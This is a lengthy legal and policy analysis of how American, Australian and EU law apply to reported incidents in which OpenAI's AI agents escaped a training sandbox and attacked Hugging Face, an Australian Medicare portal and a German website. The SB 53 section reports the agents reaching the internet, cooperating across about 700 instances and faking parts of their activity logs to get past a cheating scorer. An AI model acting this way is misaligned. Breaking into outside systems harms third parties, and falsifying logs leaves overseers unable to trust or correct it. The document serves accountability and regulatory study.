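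Under pressure, OpenAI set its own deadlines for publishing incidents. By 18 September it had disclosed six more outside Australia and promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready, or within 12 if they needed minor investigation. The shorter delay that month may reflect this policy, but the agent was also in a training run that OpenAI was watching more closely after July.

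### What American investigators can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. On 14 October, the commission issued demands for information. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

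The FTC can require companies to hand over documents, answer written questions and testify. If a company refuses, the commission must ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. The FTC can also act against deceptive practices without proving that anyone meant to deceive. For example, a developer that promised customers its tests could not reach outside systems could be liable even if it believed this.

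A case based on the breach alone would be harder. The FTC would have to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by wider benefits. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law. Instead, it seeks an order requiring better practices and can pursue fines if the company violates that order.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. A Senate committee can subpoena internal messages and summon the on-call staff to testify in public. Witnesses who knowingly lie can be prosecuted. So can those who defy a subpoena, if the Senate refers them to the Justice Department and prosecutors agree to act. Senators cannot fine OpenAI or order it to change its tests, but their inquiry could produce an account of the decisions inside OpenAI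 that METR was not allowed to investigate.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can subpoena records and question witnesses before deciding whether to sue. He already has regular access to OpenAI's managers under the 2025 memorandum. He can also use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without proof of intent. A court might have to decide whether 700 agents attacking one company amounted to one violation or many. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach under California's SB 53 depends on how that law defines a critical safety incident.

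### Proving intent or negligence

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The agents' reasoning suggests they knew Hugging Face was off limits, but software is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would need to prove that someone at OpenAI intended the access. Nobody there appears to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. Proving that managers were reckless would not be enough, because the parts of the law that cover reckless damage still require intentional access.

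Repeated incidents could weaken that defence. Courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that repeated the test after July with the same weak isolation would be much more exposed to liability than OpenAI was at the time.

A victim suing for negligence would not have to prove intent. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

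cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose keeping the hacking tests closed for another two weeks in July would have cost OpenAI $2 million, and an escape would have caused $100 million of damage. With these invented figures, restarting was careless if the chance of an escape was above 2%. In early May, the chance might reasonably have seemed much smaller than that. By 7 July, the agents had reached the internet in training and taken administrator control of the package store, so a victim could argue that the chance was far higher.

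OpenAI could reply that it had blocked every flaw it knew about and that the next one was new even to the store's maker. That is a reasonable defence of its repairs but a weaker one of its decision to restart, because a court normally asks whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it would happen. Similar weaknesses in Anthropic's tests would not necessarily clear OpenAI either. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, even though most tugs did not carry them.

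Since January 2026, California has also barred developers from arguing in a civil case that they are not liable because an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it.

The type of loss may be the bigger obstacle for Hugging Face. It spent money on investigators and rebuilding machines. Negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses between companies with no relevant contract. The hacking law lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an attack, but only if they can show a violation, which again raises the problem of intent. Hugging Face might have a stronger claim if it could show damage to its property or a breach of its terms of use.

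### Australia's proposed law

The Australian Federal Police did not investigate the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, though the police's explanation does not establish that. The government plainly thinks the law has a gap. It commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November.

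The review recommended considering mandatory reporting deadlines for cyber incidents involving agents and for misaligned behaviour, which could include an agent ignoring its limits without stealing anything. It also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and called for closer engagement with frontier developers. The government has published the recommendations but not the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

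The review's most direct answer to the problem of intent is a possible "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone wanted the break-in, and would examine choices such as letting the test continue on 27 June. Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, but the government has agreed only to consider extending it to AI. Courts would also have to decide which steps were reasonable in a field with few settled standards.

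On the same day, the government announced that it would legislate six duties for frontier developers operating in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists them:

- Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment.
- Identify and manage serious risks.
- Allow independent evaluation of models.
- Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
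- Publish safety and security frameworks.
- Respond to updated rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". It would oversee internal development as well as public products, which matters because both OpenAI breaches involved agents that customers could not use. The government has not published a draft law or said which companies it would cover, how large the penalties would be or when the duties would begin. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes the reporting duty as immediate, but the government has not set a deadline in hours or days. Information Age expects the legislation in 2027.

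Home Affairs has also ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find settings that agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The old Medicare portal had such a weakness, which a human intruder could also have used.

A parliamentary committee's final report was more detailed. Its 46 recommendations include clear reporting deadlines and evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Companies that train models abroad could meet the same requirements through other countries' AI safety institutes. Australia needs such an arrangement because its regulator would struggle to inspect a test in San Francisco.

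The committee would also stop regulators from using information in a compulsory incident report to penalise the company that filed the report, though regulators could still gather evidence independently. Companies would then have less reason to hide an incident. But when agents act inside a developer's own systems, the developer may hold nearly all the evidence, so a regulator would need strong powers to obtain the original logs separately.

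## California's SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest AI developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the most serious incidents to the state, but the law does not give officials the power to stop a model. State officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach, because nearly all the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or damage on a huge scale. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, with faster reporting in New York and independent audits in Illinois.

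### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and developers would have needed a way to shut down the models they controlled. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called these requirements "not onerous". The bill would also have required an outside audit every year, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

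Newsom then appointed a group of experts to propose an alternative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group finished that June, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would design their own precautions, since they know the technology best, and disclose enough for others to check those precautions.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists legislators' concessions to opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made developers' reports on internal risks confidential, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The last change later mattered a great deal for OpenAI.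 Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI lobbied against it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

### What developers must do

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

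Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

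| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model's uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By the day of release |
| Include summaries of risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers | By the day of release |
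| Send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |

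The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The law sets no standards for these. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside evaluation, but could apparently comply by writing that it does very little. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

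Suppose a start-up trains a model with 9.6×10^25 FLOP and then uses another 6×10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.02×10^26, so the start-up is a frontier developer. It earned $450 million in 2026, and a sister company with the same owner earned $100 million. Their combined $550 million makes the start-up a large frontier developer in 2027.

Suppose a large frontier developer covered by SB 53 releases a model on 1 March. It must publish its transparency report by then. On 10 March it drops a test from its framework. It doesn't need permission for the change, but it must publish the new version and its reasons by 9 April. On 1 May it discovers a critical safety incident, which it must report by 16 May. If it misses that deadline and has also skipped a safeguard its framework promised, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, or $2 million in all. A smaller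 frontier developer would also have to report the incident, but the law's penalty clause covers only large developers.

SB 53 holds developers to the promises in their frameworks only until they change them, which they are free to do. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. The law required the company only to publish and justify the new policy.

### Reports on internal use

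Large developers must send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. These summaries could be valuable, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. But the office must restrict access to staff who need to see them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned that its agents had reached the internet in May. SB 53 also gives the office no power to order a developer to make changes in response to a summary.

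### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its work creates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protections don't cover disclosures to the press, or contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill. Employees in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

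A safety engineer who is fired after making a report can sue and ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. She has to show that the report probably contributed to her firing. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. Private parties cannot sue over other breaches of the Act, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

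Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. The person who reports a concern gets monthly updates, and the company's directors and officers see the reports at least every quarter. A director or officer accused in a report does not see that report. Senior managers at OpenAI might have learned about the agents' message board through such a channel in June 2026, though a quarterly summary would probably have arrived too late to prevent an attack two weeks later.

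### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The reporting duty applies only to frontier models. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or of the research model that did most of the hacking. Even if both are above the 10^26 FLOP threshold, the breach must also fit one of the four categories of critical safety incident for the duty to apply.

| Category | What happened | Does it fit? |
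|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury | No known death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack, but no casualties and no reported damage near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
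| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents escaped their sandbox and faked parts of their own activity logs | Arguable |

Only the deception category requires no actual harm. Its first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Mission Local reports that the agents faked logs, which is deceptive. Exploiting a flaw in the package store was not necessarily deceptive.

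The deception must also have been meant to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. If the agents faked logs to mislead the scorer they expected to check for cheating, OpenAI could argue that a scorer only grades a test. But a scorer that checks for cheating also does some monitoring.

The law excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets this exclusion as covering the test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking of assigned targets, not to see whether the agents would deceive the company or escape.

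The last element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to establish. About 700 agents cooperated to break into an outside company, and the same abilities could do far more damage at a power company or a hospital. OpenAI could answer that the agents were only trying to pass a test and fell far short of causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, which contained much of the evidence about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach, but the deception category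 makes this less certain than Snow suggested, and filing a report would have been the cautious choice.

If the breach was reportable, OpenAI had 15 days after discovering it to report it to the state. Its investigators connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 4 August. OpenAI had publicly announced its role by then, but an announcement does not replace a report to the state. OpenAI staff had found the agents' message board on 27 June. If that discovery was reportable on its own, the deadline would have been 12 July, the second day of the attack.

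SB 1047 might have covered the breach. It would have required developers to report certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm within 72 hours, including a serious failure of a developer's controls, even if nobody had been hurt. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the breach would have qualified.

SB 53 offers another way to hold OpenAI responsible, because it requires the company to follow its own Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models that reach High capability in cybersecurity and are widely used inside the company. If OpenAI ran such models without those safeguards in July, it may have broken the law even though the breach was not reportable.

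### A penalty worth eight minutes of revenue

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than two hours in 2025, when its annual revenue was $4.59 billion, and in about eight minutes at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. A developer could easily save more than $1 million by skipping a test it promised in its framework and releasing a model one day earlier.

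A court might find many violations in one case, and a lawsuit could expose internal documents that a company preparing to sell shares would rather keep private. A finding that a developer lied about safety could also drive away customers. The publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, but there will be no publicity unless someone discovers the violation.

### The first year

Most leading developers had published frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law mainly made existing promises enforceable.

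The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

The first prominent accusation of violating SB 53 came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety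 law*). It believed this model could not, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, replied that it did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI, which wrote the rule, should have clarified it before the release. SB 53 excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework meant, and vague wording would help the company.

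The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny investigating the complaint. California has announced no penalty under SB 53 so far.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and does not mention SB 53. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Other states can also investigate without a frontier AI law. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its own subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August.

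Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or an incident in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. The developers disclosed some of these incidents voluntarily, but Reuters revealed the German one.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315.

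| State | What the law adds | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Incident reports within 72 hours | The state could warn other possible victims while an attack is still under way |
| New York | Registration of large developers | Officials would know which companies have duties |
| New York | A dedicated office, DIGIT | Specialist staff could compare companies' reports and notice gaps |
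| New York | Penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations | A second violation would cost more, though still little for a large developer |
| Illinois | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Someone outside the company would check whether it follows its own framework |

A faster deadline helps only with incidents that developers must report. If New York interprets its definition of a critical safety incident as narrowly as California did, a breach like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported there too.

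The Illinois audits fill a larger gap. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had to rely on published documents, whereas an auditor could have examined OpenAI's internal records and asked its staff how they had understood the rule. But an auditor can only check a company against the framework it wrote, so a developer that makes few promises may pass more easily than one that makes many.

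### California's bills on outside assessment

California's legislature returned to outside checks in 2026 with two bills, which Nair (2026) identifies as SB 813 and AB 1405. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes them as creating a framework for independent safety assessments and setting standards for AI auditors. OpenAI endorsed both on 9 September, while they awaited Newsom's decision. About three weeks later, CBS News reported that he had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards. It did not name them, but they may well have been these two.

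The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and avoid certain conflicts of interest. This could stop a developer from hiring an audit firm that hoped to sell it other services or whose staff expected jobs with the developer.

Under the 2025 version of SB 813, the state would approve private bodies to certify developers, and certification would be voluntary. Nair writes that the 2026 bill makes independent assessments mandatory, but the Washington Examiner mentions only a framework for them. If assessments are still voluntary, careful developers may be the only ones to seek them.

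Newsom also signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

### Is SB 53 too weak?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their frameworks. The group expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It has been right so far, since the main public accusation came from a watchdog group. The paper also quotes Newsom's own statement that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance,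 including safety and accountability, and found that it matched them only partially or vaguely.

The best defence of SB 53 is that it was meant to gather evidence for later laws. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. Disclosure can help governments decide what to do next. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also helped lead Newsom's 2025 working group and has since joined Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of the approach.

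Still, Singer and colleagues agree that SB 53 should not be the last law, and that California needs to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach supports their point, because a law designed to gather evidence should collect warnings like this one, and the state did not require a report.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, in which agents downloaded private code, and probably the Medicare breach. But it might miss an agent that takes over a public website without reading anything confidential.

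### Paperwork and smaller rivals

Critics also worry about cost. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, said OpenAI's proposal could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller competitors would have to pay for more staff, technology and committees (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He also thought the protections might be necessary. His company sells AI control systems and might benefit from stricter rules, so he had little commercial reason to warn against them. A year earlier, OpenAI had told Newsom that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

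The objection is weak against SB 53 as written. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue does not need to publish a framework, and its transparency report can be short. A larger developer can reuse its system card for the report. A requirement to monitor every training run would cost developers much more. Legislators could limit that requirement to large developers too, but a small company's agents can also break into other people's systems.

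Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, because an efficiently trained model can fall below that law's compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Conflicting state rules

According to the trade publication PYMNTS, OpenAI argued in 2025 that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit if American companies had to follow "inconsistent standards". But the state frontier laws are fairly similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline need not conflict with California's 15-day one, because a company can meet the shorter deadline everywhere. Conflicts are more likely if states disagree about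 what counts as an incident or what an audit must cover.

SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' catastrophic risks. The state can accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. A developer that chose this option would report under the federal system, and breaking the federal rules would also violate SB 53.

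### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban from a budget bill, and supporters later failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. The administration can also try to withhold some federal grants from states with such laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, or persuade Congress to override it.

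Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026. That month, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to immediately regulate large AI models and their developers. Bonta supports federal regulation but has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A federal law that set only minimum requirements could leave New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's audits in place. If Congress instead made California's rules a national maximum, developers would have one set of rules to follow, but New York's deadline and Illinois's audit requirement would no longer apply.

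## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to document it. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules and take their models off the European market. So far the Commission has enforced the rules only by questioning the companies.

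### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. That is a thousandth of California's threshold, so the rules cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier. Under Article 53, the provider of such a model must:

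- keep technical documentation on its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training

These duties mainly help business customers, copyright holders and regulators. They would do little to stop a model from helping someone attack a power grid.

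### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

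| Article | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 52 | Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it |
| 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| 55(1)(b) | Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level |
| 55(1)(c) | Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay |
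| 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack |

A company can work out its training compute before it starts a large run, so it may have to notify the Commission months before it has a finished model. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 figure, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves a good deal open, including how much testing is enough. Independent experts filled in the details in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for those with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the safety chapter must do roughly the following:

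1. Write a safety framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before release.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. The list must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
3. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. Independent outside evaluators must take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.
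4. Add safeguards, and protect the weights from criminals and disloyal employees.
5. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it is not, the company must strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back.
6. Send the AI Office a report with the test results and the reasons for release. In limited cases the report may follow up to 15 working days after release.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own Preparedness Framework in 2025, but as a signatory to the Code it still has to assess harmful manipulation. The Code therefore limits a company's freedom to choose which risks it assesses. The company still decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

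The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Under the Code, a company must report a serious breach like the one at Hugging Face even if it causes no other harm, whereas California did not require OpenAI to report that breach.

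OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July 2026, which would have given it until 25 July to report. It met that date at least informally, since Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

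#### Who has signed

On 9 September 2026 the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other leading Chinese developers |

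The Code's list of signatories had 26 names when Kroet (2025) reported the first signatures in August 2025. Only small companies have left it since. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. Any other developer must devise its own "alternative adequate means" of proving compliance and defend them. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as Google but a less certain way to meet them. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. But the Code itself creates no binding obligations, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* points out, so the Commission would have to show that a company had broken the Act, not just the Code.

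### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's powers become more intrusive in stages. Under Article 91 it can request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold talks with the developer before the Commission makes such a request, and the Commission can fine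 a developer that ignores one.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the fixed sum matters only for smaller companies. Anthropic's turnover in 2025 was $4.59 billion, which gives a maximum of

0.03 × $4.59 billion = $137.7 million, or about $138 million.

The maximum fine depends on a company's turnover in the financial year before the decision. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine decided in 2027 could exceed $1 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

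The Commission can also fine a developer for negligence, so, unlike an American prosecutor, it would not need to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

A draft described by Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* would also give the Commission five years to fine a platform or model operator. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

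### Questions but no fines

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitored models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

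The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

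Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission always starts with requests for information and could also open investigations. Her remarks, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), suggest that what the press called an investigation was still a preliminary inquiry. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, partly because companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. A reporting deadline cannot solve that problem because it starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident, but the duty to monitor models might solve it if the AI Office enforces that duty.

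### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI systems but left the duties of frontier developers in place. High-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers have until December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

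The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 53 and 55 or the power to fine model developers. If OpenAI sells a model to a company that uses it to rank job applicants, the Omnibus delays the rules for the ranking system, but OpenAI's duties for the underlying model already apply.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban could affect any developer whose chatbot makes images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Office also supervises chatbots and other systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one regulator can examine both ChatGPT and the model behind it.

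### Developers outside Europe

The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, except for some open-source models.

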